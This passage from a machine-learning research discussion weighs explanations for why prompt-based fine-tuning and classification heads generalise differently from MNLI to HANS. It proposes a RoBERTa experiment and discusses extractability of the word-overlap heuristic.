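The penalty's effect partly fits the data explanation because a penalised model also learns less of the overlap rule. The fading advantage fits the idea of small changes because a model trained on more data moves further from its starting point, so the starting point should matter less. The data explanation accounts for the similarity of the two methods on larger training sets, but not for their difference on smaller ones.

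An experiment could separate the explanations better by training RoBERTa on the same MNLI pairs with a random head, a fitted head and a prompt, then comparing the models on HANS at equal MNLI accuracy. If feature distortion is the main problem, the fitted head should do about as well as the prompt, and both should beat the random head. If small changes matter more, the models whose outputs stay closest to the linear approximation should do best, whichever output layer they have. If the training data determine the outcome, all three models should make similar errors, and adding counterexamples should help them all.

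Under the data explanation, the output layer could still matter in one way, by affecting extractability. Lovering and colleagues found that T5, a text generator, needed more counterexamples than BERT, RoBERTa or GPT-2. They suggest that this may be because they gave it a classification head instead of the text output it had in pretraining. This is only weak evidence, because the other models also had new heads. *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible* (2021) uses the same measure of extractability for word overlap and negation cues. Measuring extractability in one pretrained model, once with a classification head and once with a prompt, would show whether the prompt makes grammar easier to learn relative to word overlap. If it does, the prompted model should need fewer counterexamples to stop relying on the overlap rule.
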